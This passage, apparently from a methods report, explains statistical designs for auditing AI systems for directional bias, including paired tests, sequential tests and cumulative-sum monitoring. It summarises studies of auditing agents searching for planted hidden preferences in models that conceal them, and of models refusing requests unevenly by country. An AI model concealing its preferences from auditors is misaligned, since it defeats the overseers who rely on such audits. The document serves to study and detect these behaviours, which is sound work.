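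The team can estimate τ, the standard deviation of reviewers' strictness, from the spread of the reviewers' averages. If each reviewer scored 100 random answers and all were equally strict, their averages would have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the observed standard deviation is 0.224, the variance due to strictness is about 0.224² − 0.1², or 0.04, so τ is about 0.2.

Suppose the team also has 1,500 answers that it has good reason to consider fair, and wants to compare them with 1,500 answers under review. If 15 reviewers score one set and another 15 score the other, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.082, and the test has 34% power against a bias of 0.1. With the same workload, each of the 30 reviewers could instead score 50 answers from each set without knowing which is which. A reviewer's strictness would then affect both averages equally and cancel out of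 the difference, which would reduce the standard error to 0.037 and raise power to 86%.

Mixing the sets in this way even cancels the effect of strictness shared by all reviewers, as long as that strictness affects both sets equally. It would not correct for a blind spot that makes reviewers miss the slant itself.

Having two or more reviewers score some of the same answers makes it easier to compare the reviewers, because the answer's own lean can't explain a difference between two scores for the same answer. Suppose the lean of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.87 and reading errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that the scores have a standard deviation of about 1. If two reviewers score 50 different answers each, the estimated difference in their strictness has a standard error of 0.2. If they score the same 50 answers, the standard error is 0.1.

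Not every pair of reviewers has to share answers. If Anna shares answers with Ben, and Ben with Carla, the team can compare Anna with Carla through Ben, although less precisely. But if the reviewers form two groups with no answers in common, the team can't compare the groups this way.

Overlap between reviewers cannot establish the zero point of the bias scale. If every reviewer's strictness were 0.1 higher and every answer's bias 0.1 lower, all the scores would be the same. To separate the two, reviewers must score some answers whose bias the team already knows.

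### New answers or second reviews

A team with capacity for 3,000 reviews could score 3,000 answers once or 1,500 answers twice. Scoring more answers once is usually better for estimating an average lean, even when reviewers are unreliable and second reviews would reduce reading errors.

Let *v* be the standard deviation of the answers' own leans and *r* that of reading errors. Leaving strictness aside, if *R* reviews cover each answer *k* times, then

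variance of the average = (*k* × *v*² + *r*²)/*R*.

For a fixed total number of reviews, reading errors contribute the same amount whether the reviews go to new answers or to answers already reviewed. The answers' own variation contributes more as *k* rises, because the sample contains fewer answers. One review per answer is therefore best, no matter how large the reading errors are. If *v* and *r* are both 1, detecting a bias of 0.1 with 80% power takes 1,237 reviews when each answer gets one and 1,855 when each gets two.

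*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about training data for machine learning. It finds that when examples are cheap and labels expensive, labelling many examples once is better than labelling a few several times, as long as the workers' quality exceeds a threshold. Estimating an average lean requires no such threshold, since under the formula reading new answers is better than rereading old ones at any level of reading error.

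The advice changes when new answers are scarce or expensive. Suppose only 700 answers exist, with *v* and *r* both equal to 1. One review of each answer gives 59% power against a bias of 0.1, and two reviews by different people give 70%. Unlimited reviews would give 84%. If more answers are available but preparing one costs *c* times as much as a review, the best number of reviews per answer is about √*c* × *r*/*v*. When *c* is 4 and *r* equals *v*, the best number is two, but this saves only about 10% compared with a single review.

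Second reviews also show how large the reading errors are, and they help when a decision depends on one particular answer. In those cases the two reviewers need not record the same thing. Tsitsiklis gives an example in which two sensors measure the same value, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each may send only one bit. If one reports whether the value is 1 or 2 and the other whether it is 1 or 3, the two bits together identify the value exactly. If both report only whether the value is above a cut-off, the bits can't always identify it. Similarly, one reviewer could record which side an answer favours and the other whether the lean is strong or mild.

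### A bias in one topic

Pooling works so well against an even bias because every answer contributes to it. If the bias affects only one topic, the unaffected answers dilute it. Suppose the answers cover ten topics equally and those on one topic lean by 0.3. The overall average shifts by only 0.03, and a pooled test with 80% power needs

6.18/0.03² ≈ 6,900 answers.

The alternative is to test each topic separately and apply the Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The false-alarm rate for each topic is then 0.5%, and its threshold is 2.576 standard errors. Detecting a shift of 0.3 takes

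(2.576 + 0.842)²/0.3² ≈ 130 answers

in the affected topic. Since nobody knows in advance which topic that is, the team needs 130 answers on each, or 1,300 in total. This is less than a fifth of the number for the pooled test.

Separate tests for each reviewer did badly because random assignment spreads the bias evenly, so reviewers' shares differ only by chance. Topics can differ in their true lean, but when they don't, testing them separately requires many more answers. If every topic leans by 0.1, a pooled test needs 618 answers, while ten corrected tests need about 2,350 for an 80% chance that at least one detects the bias.

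A team that doesn't know how the bias is spread can run both kinds of test and split the false-alarm rate between them. It might allow 2.5% for the pooled test and 0.25% for each of ten topics. The pooled test then needs about 785 answers to detect an even bias of 0.1, and the topic tests need about 1,480 to detect a shift of 0.3 in one topic. Those numbers are 27% and 14% higher than if the team had guessed the pattern correctly and run only the right kind of test, but this modest increase protects it against a wrong guess. The team must fix the list of topics before it sees the scores, because anyone who searches enough subdivisions will find one that seems biased.

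Differences in reviewers' strictness affect topic tests more than pooled ones, and the choice of reviewers for a topic can matter more than the number of answers. Suppose the 3,000 answers include 300 on each of ten topics, and τ is again 0.2. If three specialists score all the answers on their own topic, the topic's average has a standard error of 0.13, and a corrected test detects a shift of 0.3 only 40% of the time. If each of the 30 reviewers instead scores ten answers on every topic, the standard error falls to 0.068 and the test detects the same shift 97% of the time.

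Specialists may notice slants that others would miss, so a team may still prefer them. The team can have each specialist also score fair answers on the same topic. This shows how that person scores when there is no slant, which helps separate the specialist's scoring habits from bias in the answers.

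## Finding an unbiased reference and the direction to test

Asking specialists to score fair answers works only if the team knows which answers are fair. The calculations so far have assumed a known unbiased reference, usually an average lean score of zero or a "yes" rate of 50%. This reference is often the weakest part of a test for bias, and reviewing more answers does not improve it. The team must also decide which kind of lean to look for, because a test for one kind can miss another completely.

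### Lean in the answers and lean in the evidence

Suppose the 3,000 questions in the running example all ask whether some result is reassuring, and the AI systems answer "yes" to 1,650 of them, or 55%. The team can't tell from this count alone whether the systems are biased, because that depends on how often the evidence supports "yes". If it does so on 50% of the questions, the systems have a bias of 5 percentage points towards reassurance. At 55% they have no bias, and at 60% they have a bias of 5 points towards alarm.

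In terms of lean scores,

average lean score = average lean of the evidence + directional bias.

More answers give a more precise estimate of the left-hand side, but they don't show how to divide it between the two terms on the right. Someone has to estimate separately where the evidence leans, and any error in that estimate becomes an error in the measured bias.

### The error floor

Suppose a system is fair, but the team's zero point is off by 0.03 standard deviations, so fair answers seem to lean by that amount. In the yes/no version, this is like expecting 50% "yes" answers when the evidence supports 51.5%. The table shows how often a one-sided test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would then report a bias.

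| Answers | Standard error | Apparent lean, in standard errors | Chance of accusing a fair system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.3 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.9 | 24% |
| 3,000 | 0.018 | 1.6 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 3.0 | 91% |

A larger sample makes a false finding of bias more likely, because the test becomes precise enough to detect the error in the reference. If the error goes the other way, a real bias of 0.03 looks like zero however many answers the team reviews.

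If a team can argue that its reference is wrong by at most 0.03, it can keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% by reporting a bias only when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above 0.03. Detecting a bias of 0.1 with 80% power then takes about 1,260 answers if the reference is exact, and about 3,860 if it is off by the full 0.03 in the direction that makes the bias look smaller. In the second case, the team could not reliably detect a bias of 0.06 or less, however many answers it reviewed.

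The standard error falls to 0.03 at about 1,100 answers. After that, the team will usually gain more by improving the reference than by reviewing more answers.

### Questions that results later settle

Some questions get a definite answer later. If an AI system predicts that a finding will replicate, for example, someone can try to replicate it. The team can then compare the number of wrongly reassuring answers with the number of wrongly alarming ones. If the system is right on 80% of such questions, about 500 are enough to detect a 5-point surplus of one kind of error with 80% power.

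An unbiased system can look biased when people choose which questions to follow up. Suppose such a system gives 100 wrongly reassuring answers and 100 wrongly alarming ones. The team investigates half of all alarming answers, because they call for action, but only a tenth of the reassuring ones. It finds 50 wrongly alarming answers and 10 wrongly reassuring ones, and concludes that the system is far too pessimistic. The team can avoid this by choosing at random, before it sees any answers, which questions to follow up.

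Random choice doesn't help with questions that nobody can settle. Most known results come from cheap, short experiments, whereas researchers can't safely check the assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues. A system could be unbiased on questions with known results but biased on those assessments.

### Source texts

When the task is to summarise a document, the document itself can serve as the reference. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, *Royal Society Open Science*, 2025) used this approach on 4,900 summaries by ten language models of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. The study counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantifier, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

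A reviewer would probably accept a summary that changed "was associated with" to "is associated with", but over many summaries the bias towards generalising was large. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When asked simply to summarise them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 31 generalised conclusions, ChatGPT-4o 65 and LLaMA 3.3 70B 89. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across all the models.

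Many of the source texts already had generalised conclusions, which limited the increase the comparison could detect. Among the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 had one, so a summary could add one in only 12 cases. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries had 30 more generalised conclusions than the medical abstracts but only 3 more than the general science ones. That small increase is weak evidence that the model was more faithful to the general science abstracts.

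Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the original conclusions were warranted. By their standard, a summary that repeats an overstated claim is unbiased, and one that tones it down is biased toward understatement. That standard is reasonable when someone asks only for a summary, but it would be wrong for a research question, where the system should judge how much the evidence supports.

### Experts, other models and earlier answers

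A panel of experts can judge the evidence for itself. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research. The odds of a generalised conclusion in the models' summaries were 6.7 times the odds in the articles and 4.9 times the odds in the experts' summaries. The measured bias was therefore large against either reference, but its size depended on which was used. The experts' odds were about 1.3 times those of the articles, but the published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.4, so this sample could not show whether the experts also generalised more than the articles did.

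An expert panel also needs to be large. If experts' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, a panel needs about 45 of them to bring the standard error of its average down to 0.03. Averaging doesn't remove a lean the experts share. For instance, people who study scheming probably take it more seriously than other researchers do, and people who build AI products may take it less seriously. A team could recruit from both groups and treat the gap between their averages as a rough guide to how wrong its reference might be. Like reviewers, the experts should answer before they see the AI's answers.

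Other models are a cheaper reference, but they can share the bias. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the medical abstracts had 50 generalised conclusions and LLaMA 2's had 51. Using either model as the reference for the other would have revealed almost no bias, even though each had added about 30 generalised conclusions relative to the abstracts.

Comparing new answers with earlier ones has the same weakness. ChatGPT-4o produced 65 generalised conclusions, compared with 50 from GPT-4 Turbo and 20 in the abstracts, so a comparison with the older model would have revealed only a third of the newer model's lean. Earlier answers are still useful for detecting a change, provided that both systems answer the same questions, because the evidence may lean differently on different questions.

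### Pairs of questions that differ in one feature

A team can avoid judging the evidence by asking each question in two versions that differ only in a feature that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, it might ask whether a set of test results is reassuring, attributing the tested model to the team's own laboratory in one version and to a competitor in the other. An unbiased system should answer "yes" equally often in both versions.

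Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, applied this idea to 24 language models. Users asked for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, and paired versions of each request exchanged the countries of the user and the affected party. For each model, let *b* be the number of requests that it refused only in the first version and *c* the number that it refused only in the second. The measure of bias was

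(*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *c*),

which is 0 if changes go both ways equally often and 1 or −1 if they all go the same way. When one party came from the US or an ally and the other from China or an ally, the size of this imbalance was on average 0.14 larger than chance would produce. On average, the models were less likely to refuse to help someone reduce another party's power when that party was on the US side.

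Martorell and colleagues also checked the reference. They swapped two neutral countries whose order was arbitrary, so any measured bias would have to come from an error in the method. The average imbalance was 0.004 below the chance level, with a 95% interval from 0.04 below to 0.04 above. A team that designs its own pairs should include a similar check, because an edit meant to change one feature may also change the tone or the apparent strength of the evidence.

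### The full paired method

Martorell and colleagues chose their features by hand, but in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models propose the features as well as write the pairs. They tested seven models on three yes/no tasks: whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student.

To generate candidate features, software first sorted the inputs for each task into ten groups of similar texts and picked three from each group. A language model read these 30 texts and suggested features that might influence a decision, such as an applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It did not see any of the tested models' decisions. For each feature, it described one edit that would strengthen the feature and one that would weaken it.

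Another model then used these descriptions to write two versions of each application. A third model checked the pairs and rejected features whose edits also changed something else. This check removed 42% of the features left after duplicates were removed. For the hiring task, the two steps together reduced 260 suggestions to 90.

Per-answer review would struggle here because a reviewer who saw only one answer from a pair might find its argument satisfactory, even when the other answer argues the opposite. In one pair, a janitor with an income of $156,564 applied for a loan, and the two versions differed only in his stated ethnicity. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the Caucasian applicant because such a high income for a janitor suggested fraud, but it approved the African American applicant and called the income strong.

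#### McNemar's test

Most pairs receive the same decision twice and show no effect of the feature. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, those in which the decision changes. If *b* pairs get a "yes" only with the feature strengthened and *c* get a "yes" only with it weakened, then

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

If the feature has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, and *z* approximately follows the standard bell curve. Suppose 300 of 1,500 pairs are discordant, 180 one way and 120 the other. The difference in "yes" rates is 60/1,500, or 4 percentage points, and *z* is 3.46. Chance would produce a *z* at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 0.05% of the time.

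Peters and Chin-Yee's summary study shows how pairing can strengthen the evidence. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet summarised the medical abstracts, it added a generalised conclusion in 22 cases and removed one in 2. Their regression, which covered all the models and adjusted for prompts and settings, found no significant difference between this model's summaries and the abstracts (*p* = 0.064), but McNemar's test on the 24 changed cases gives *p* < 0.001.

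#### Correction and staged stopping

Arcuschin and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction to account for the number of candidate features. With 90 candidates, the false-alarm rate per candidate is 0.05/90, or 0.056%, so *z* must be at least 3.45 in either direction. The example with 300 discordant pairs only just passes this threshold.

To save work, they tested the features in stages. The first stage used about 200 pairs for each feature, and the number doubled at each later stage. At each stage, they accepted a feature as significant if *z* exceeded the final threshold divided by √*t*, where *t* is the share of the available pairs used so far. With 90 candidates, the threshold is 6.9 after a quarter of the pairs, 4.9 after half and 3.45 at the end. Once a feature had at least 25 discordant pairs, they abandoned it if its chance of eventually reaching significance fell below 1%. Together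 these rules saved about a third of the work of testing every feature on all its pairs.

The final stage uses the full corrected threshold, even though earlier stages could already have raised a false alarm. Each feature's true false-alarm rate can therefore be somewhat higher than the nominal rate, but under the normal approximation it is at most double.

Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for biases that a model does not mention, so they discarded any feature the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of discordant pairs. A team that wants to measure the total lean should keep such features. In a follow-up test on hiring, better English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the method excluded this effect because the model cited English proficiency in 79% of its responses.

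### What the paired tests found

The tests detected 52 unmentioned biases, which changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with a median of 3.1. Each result came from 766 to 2,500 pairs.

In six of the seven models, all 22 gender biases favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured the minority group. Women did better whether the edit was meant to favour men or women, so the gender result did not depend on which version was labelled "positive". Because the models' biases tend to run in the same direction, another model can be a poor reference. In the admissions task, white-sounding names lowered the acceptance rate by 5.8 points with Gemma 3 12B and by 4.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4. Using Claude as the reference for Gemma would have reduced the apparent bias to 1.2 points.

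The 52 published 95% confidence intervals treat the two versions of each application as unrelated samples. This makes them too wide, so only 35 exclude zero, which seems to contradict the test results. For Gemma 3 12B, flawless English raised loan approvals by 3.5 points over 2,191 pairs, and the published interval runs from 1.1 to 6.0 points. The *p*-value from McNemar's test implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, so an interval that accounts for the pairing would run from about 2.2 to 4.8. A team should calculate its intervals from the differences within pairs.

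A feature that fails the test may still matter. Arcuschin and colleagues took four features that their method had flagged and five that it had not, generated new pairs for them three times, and tested all the pairs on Gemma 3 12B. The flagged features changed the acceptance rate by an average of 1.6 points, and the unflagged ones by 2.0 points. The method reported a bias only when the evidence was strong, and effects of this size were often too small to meet that standard.

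### How many pairs a test needs

Let *D* be the share of pairs that are discordant and Δ the difference in "yes" rates. Within each pair, the difference between the two answers is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is approximately *D*. The number of pairs needed is therefore about

*n* = (z_α + z_β)² × *D* / Δ².

Suppose a team wants to detect a difference of 3 percentage points in a direction it chose beforehand, and expects 10% of pairs to be discordant. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it needs

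6.18 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 687 pairs,

or 1,374 answers. Two unrelated sets of answers with "yes" rates near 50% would need about 3,430 each, five times as many in total. Pairing saves most when few pairs are discordant. If 20% of pairs were discordant, the team would need twice as many.

Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest effects that their tests could detect with 80% power if 20% of pairs were discordant. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per feature, which is typical after their correction, the minimum was 13.1 points for 200 pairs, 6.5 points for 800 and 4.6 points for 1,600. Their median detected bias was smaller than all of these. Some tests could detect smaller effects because fewer pairs were discordant, but chance probably contributed to some detections too. With 1,600 pairs and 20% discordant, a bias of 3.1 points would reach significance only about 30% of the time. Many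 biases of that size may have gone undetected, and those that were detected were probably somewhat overestimated.

### What pairing misses

A paired test detects a bias only if the bias depends on the feature the test varies. Suppose an AI system too often recommends one research agenda, such as studying models' internal workings. A team asks it which project to fund next and varies the name of the laboratory that proposed the project. The system recommends the same agenda in both versions, so there are no discordant pairs and the test does not detect the bias.

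The team could swap the agendas, attributing each one's results to the other. A system that always recommended the same agenda would then be ignoring the results. But a fair system might have good reasons from outside the text to expect more from one agenda, so it wouldn't always switch its recommendation. The swap changes something that may legitimately affect the answer, so the team again needs someone to judge how large a difference is fair.

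Reversing the wording of a question has a similar limit. Suppose we ask a system whether a model has become more honest, and then whether it has failed to become more honest. A system that tends to say "yes" to everything will contradict itself, but one that leans towards reassurance will go undetected because its answers, "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, are consistent.

Mirrored evidence is a better test for that lean. One version could report that a model's honesty score rose by three points and the other that it fell by three, with the same sample size and the same flaws in the experiment. If the system accepts the rise as real more often than the fall, it may be biased towards reassurance. The difference could also reflect prior evidence that this kind of training usually improves honesty, which would justify it. The test is most convincing for questions where nobody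 has good reason to expect one result over the other.

Changing two features at once can also hide an effect. In Martorell and colleagues' control requests, which didn't shift anyone's power, models refused more often when either the user or the other party came from China or one of its allies. Swapping the two countries changed both features, so the effects cancelled and the paired comparison showed no bias.

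### When the direction is unknown

Sometimes the team knows which scale to test but not the direction of any bias. A two-sided test handles this with a modest increase in sample size, from 618 answers to 785 for detecting a bias of 0.1. The problem is harder when the bias could concern almost anything, such as a research agenda, a company, a statistical method or the novelty of a proposal.

A review can test many directions by using the Bonferroni correction, and the required sample grows slowly with the number of directions. The table uses the same 3-point difference with 10% of pairs discordant. It counts "towards novel proposals" and "away from novel proposals" as two directions.

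| Directions tested | Threshold, in standard errors | Sample multiplied by | Pairs needed per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1 | 687 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 1.9 | 1,298 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 2.8 | 1,897 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 3.6 | 2,488 |

The total number of answers needed depends on whether different tests can use the same ones. If reviewers can score each answer on every scale, testing 100 directions for a bias of 0.1 takes about 1,710 answers, compared with 618 for one direction. But a paired test needs separate edits for each feature. Testing 100 features for one direction each would take about 190,000 pairs, which is why Arcuschin and colleagues dropped unpromising features early.

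A team can also use a less strict correction, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Martorell and colleagues used. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, whereas the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding. The less strict correction suits a first search, after which the team can check each finding on new answers.

No correction can help with a direction that nobody lists. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests only the features that the language model proposes. When they deliberately hid 40 biases in a model, the method found 34. But they had chosen those biases from features the method had already proposed, so this result measures how well it tests listed features, not how often it fails to list one. The method can also miss biases involving listed features. In five runs of the loan task on one model,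 it found a gender bias every time but a bias towards minority ethnic groups only twice.

A team can look for unlisted directions by splitting the answers at random. They can examine the first half however they like, pick one suspected direction, and test it on the second half without correcting for multiple comparisons. The first half must be large enough to suggest the right direction. Suppose it contains 618 answers, and the team compares 100 unrelated directions, only one of which has a bias of 0.1. That direction will have the highest average only about half the time.

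### Searching for an unknown preference

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI auditors find a preference when they don't know what it concerns. They used versions of a small language model with a hidden preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta. Two auditing agents, Petri and AuditBench Investigator, questioned each version in 30 separate sessions. A session counted as a success only if the agent named the right preference.

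Petri succeeded in 37% of sessions with the owl model and 33% with the Fanta model. AuditBench Investigator succeeded in 13% and 17%, respectively. Yet the preferences were strong. The Fanta model named Fanta in half of its answers to questions about the relevant preference, so someone who knew what to ask could have found the bias in minutes.

Talaei and colleagues then used the unmodified base model as the reference and trained a small add-on to make it imitate the suspect model's output probabilities. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mainly copied the strongest consistent one. This made the preference more obvious in the text.

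| Hidden preference | Auditing agent | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench Investigator | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench Investigator | 17% | 67% |

The method also worked, though less well, on a model from another developer, where Petri's success rate rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. Larger add-ons did much worse on the original model, apparently because they had enough capacity to copy the concealment as well as the preference.

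In about 25% of sessions, across both the owl and Fanta models, the agent concluded that the model favoured nuclear energy, a preference nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, this was its only conclusion. Petri's instructions stated that the model had a hidden preference, which may have encouraged the agent to name one.

This makes it unsafe to accept a finding from a single session. If each session independently has a 25% chance of producing the nuclear-energy finding, at least one of 30 sessions will almost certainly produce it. Talaei and colleagues instead count the sessions in which Petri names the same preference. Before the add-on, even that comparison was weak, because Petri named the planted preference in 10 or 11 of 30 sessions and would name nuclear energy in about 7 or 8. After it, Petri named the planted preference in 21 sessions for owls and in all 30 for Fanta.

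The nuclear-energy preference might also be real and come from the base model. Running the same sessions on the base model would show whether the finding appears there too. If it does, the later training didn't cause it, but we still wouldn't know whether the base model is biased or the agents are mistaken. The method detects only differences between the two models, so it can't detect a bias they share. It also requires access to the base model and to the suspect model's output probabilities, which outside reviewers often lack.

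Talaei and colleagues expect the method to miss very weak biases, but argue that they are unlikely to change what a model does. That may be true of a single answer, but even very small shifts accumulate over a research programme.

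## Testing repeatedly as answers accumulate

A research programme's 3,000 answers usually arrive over weeks or months. If a team waits for the last one before testing, any bias affects all the work done in the meantime. Testing repeatedly as answers arrive shortens the wait, but the fixed-sample tests described so far allow only one look at the data.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Suppose the answers arrive in ten weekly batches of 300. Each week the team runs a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate on all the answers so far, and it stops at the first significant result. If the answers are unbiased, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five and nearly 20% after ten, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. For ten independent tests the probability would be 40%. It is lower here because each weekly test reuses the earlier scores,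 so the results tend to agree.

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that deciding to collect more data after a single planned test finds nothing invalidates the false-alarm rate, just as interim looks do. A team that tests 785 answers, gets an inconclusive result and then adds another 785 has a false-alarm rate of about 8%, not 5%.

One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at every look. With ten equally spaced looks, each test needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.56 standard errors. Clinical trials use such designs, but the team has to plan its looks in advance.

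### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) allows a look after every answer. It compares two hypotheses, here that the answers have no bias and that they have a bias of *d*. If lean scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a score of *x* changes the logarithm of the odds of bias by

*dx* − *d*²/2.

When *d* is 0.1, a score of 1.2 adds 0.115 and a score of −0.8 subtracts 0.085. The test works as follows:

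1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each answer, add *dx* − *d*²/2 to the total.
3. Stop and report a bias if the total reaches ln[(1 − β)/α]. Stop and report no bias of size *d* if it falls to ln[β/(1 − α)]. Otherwise, review another answer.

With a 5% false-alarm rate (α) and a 20% chance of missing the bias (β), the two limits are 2.77 and −1.56.

The total rises by an average of 0.005 per answer if the bias is 0.1 and falls by the same amount if there is none. The test therefore needs about 380 answers on average with the bias and 270 without it, compared with 618 for the fixed-sample test. If the true bias is 0.05, halfway between the hypotheses, the average is about 430. A single run can still take more than 618 answers.

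The SPRT stops once it reaches a decision. That suits a finished set of answers, but a system that passes the test may later become biased.

### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is a method for continuous monitoring that Page described in 1954. It uses the same running total but never lets it fall below zero:

*C* after this answer = max(0, *C* before it + *dx* − *d*²/2).

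The team raises an alarm when *C* reaches a threshold *h*. In the following run, *d* is 0.1 and *h* is 3.9. The first 400 answers are unbiased, and then a model update introduces a bias of 0.1. To keep the table short, both totals are updated once per 100 answers. The change at each update is 10 times the average score of those answers, minus 0.5.

| Answers | Average score | Change | SPRT total | CUSUM |
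|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | −0.06 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 101–200 | 0.03 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 201–300 | −0.11 | −1.6 | −2.9 (stops: no bias) | 0 |
| 301–400 | 0.02 | −0.3 | | 0 |
| 401–500 | 0.14 | 0.9 | | 0.9 |
| 501–600 | 0.05 | 0.0 | | 0.9 |
| 601–700 | 0.22 | 1.7 | | 2.6 |
| 701–800 | 0.09 | 0.4 | | 3.0 |
| 801–900 | 0.17 | 1.2 | | 4.2 (alarm) |

The SPRT correctly finds no bias in the first 300 answers and stops before the biased ones. If the team had kept adding scores, the total would have reached only 1.0 after 900 answers, because the scores from the early, unbiased answers would have offset the later ones.

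Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, call this offset a build-up of credit. They simulated surgeons with a 10% death rate who each lost six patients in a row shortly before the hundredth operation. At that operation, every CUSUM was above its threshold, compared with 32% of the charts that simply added up expected minus observed deaths.

### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

Planned looks and the SPRT both require the team to follow a stopping rule. Anytime-valid tests keep their false-alarm rate even if the team looks at the results whenever it likes and stops for any reason. Most use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis of no bias.

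In the yes/no version of the running example, the bettor starts with 1 unit of money, which each "yes" multiplies by 1.1 and each "no" by 0.9. If an unbiased system says "yes" half the time, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money. The team reports a bias if the money ever reaches 20. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives Ville's inequality as the basis for continuous monitoring. By this inequality, the probability of the money ever reaching 1/α without a bias is at most α. With a limit of 20, the chance of a false report is therefore at most 5%, however long the betting lasts.

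If 340 of 618 answers are "yes", or 55%, the bettor has about 22 units and the team can report a bias. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a bet of this kind is equivalent to an SPRT without the lower limit. For a bias of 0.1, the bettor needs about 600 answers on average to reach 20 units. The team must be ready to review about 870 answers for an 80% chance of reaching 20 units, compared with 618 for a single planned test. The bet requires these roughly 250 extra answers because it lets the team stop at any time.

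A valid test can still have little power, and *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that some valid procedures of this type have none. In the yes/no bet, factors of 1.1 and 0.9 suit a "yes" rate of 55%. If the true rate is 51%, the money tends to shrink, and the team will probably never report the bias. The team can guard against this by splitting the starting money equally among bets on four different sizes of bias. The winning bet may then have to grow to 80 times its own stake instead of 20, which for a bias of 0.1 takes at most about 280 more answers on average.

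Splitting the money works because an average of e-values is itself an e-value, even when they depend on one another, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes. But a team that runs a separate bet on each of ten topics and reports any that reaches 20 could have a false-alarm rate of up to 50%, because anytime validity corrects for repeated looks over time but not for the number of things tested. To keep the overall rate at or below 5%, the team needs a limit of 200 for each topic.

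*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that the guarantee also holds under any sampling scheme, even an unknown one. Reviewers may therefore choose the next questions based on earlier results, as long as an unbiased system would still say "yes" to the chosen questions no more than half the time. Answers from the same research thread can break this condition because they tend to favor the same side, which can let the bettor make money from a system with no general bias. The team can avoid this by placing one bet on each thread's overall result.

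### How long a chart takes to detect a bias

A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so it has no useful overall false-alarm rate. Its designers instead set γ, the average number of answers before a false alarm.

*E-detectors* (2022) extends e-values to this problem. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence that a change has occurred, and the CUSUM is a special case. If the team raises an alarm when the e-detector reaches γ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least γ. On the logarithmic scale of the chart, the threshold is ln γ. For one false alarm per 10,000 answers, that gives ln 10,000, or 9.21. Once a bias of *d* is present, the chart rises by *d*²/2 per answer on average, so the first-order delay is

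delay ≈ 2 ln(γ)/*d*².

For a bias of 0.1, this is about 1,840 answers.

That delay is longer than it needs to be, because the guarantee is only a lower limit. For independent scores on a bell curve, a closer approximation is

- answers before a false alarm ≈ 2(*e*ᵇ − *b* − 1)/*d*²
- delay ≈ 2(*e*⁻ᵇ + *b* − 1)/*d*²

where *b* = *h* + 1.17*d*. A threshold of 9.21 would then produce one false alarm per two million answers or so. A threshold of 3.9, as in the worked run, gives one per 10,000 and an average delay of about 600 answers. Steiner and Woodall's simulations show a similar gap. Their chart needed a threshold of only 2.9 to average one false alarm per 1,300 patients, whereas the logarithm of 1,300 is 7.2.

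A team that can simulate realistic unbiased scores should therefore use them to set the threshold. The e-detector's false-alarm guarantee is more useful when the distribution of scores is unknown. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors are the first methods with a provable false-alarm interval for many such problems.

### How much bias accumulates before detection

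In the earlier table of sample sizes, smaller biases changed more answers before a test was likely to detect them. This happens because the number needed for 80% power is 6.18/*d*², while each answer carries an average shift of only *d*. The total shift when the sample is complete is

(6.18/*d*²) × *d* = 6.18/*d*.

Halving the bias therefore doubles the total. On near-even yes/no questions, where the standard deviation is 0.5, the number of changed answers is half this total, or 3.09/*d*. This gives 31 changed answers for a 5-point tilt and 155 for a 1-point tilt, as shown in the table.

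Charts follow the same pattern. With the first-order delay, the number of answers changed before the alarm is ln(γ)/*d*. If γ is 10,000, that is 92 answers for a 5-point tilt and 460 for a 1-point tilt. With the lower threshold of 3.9, the 5-point tilt changes only about 30 answers before the alarm.

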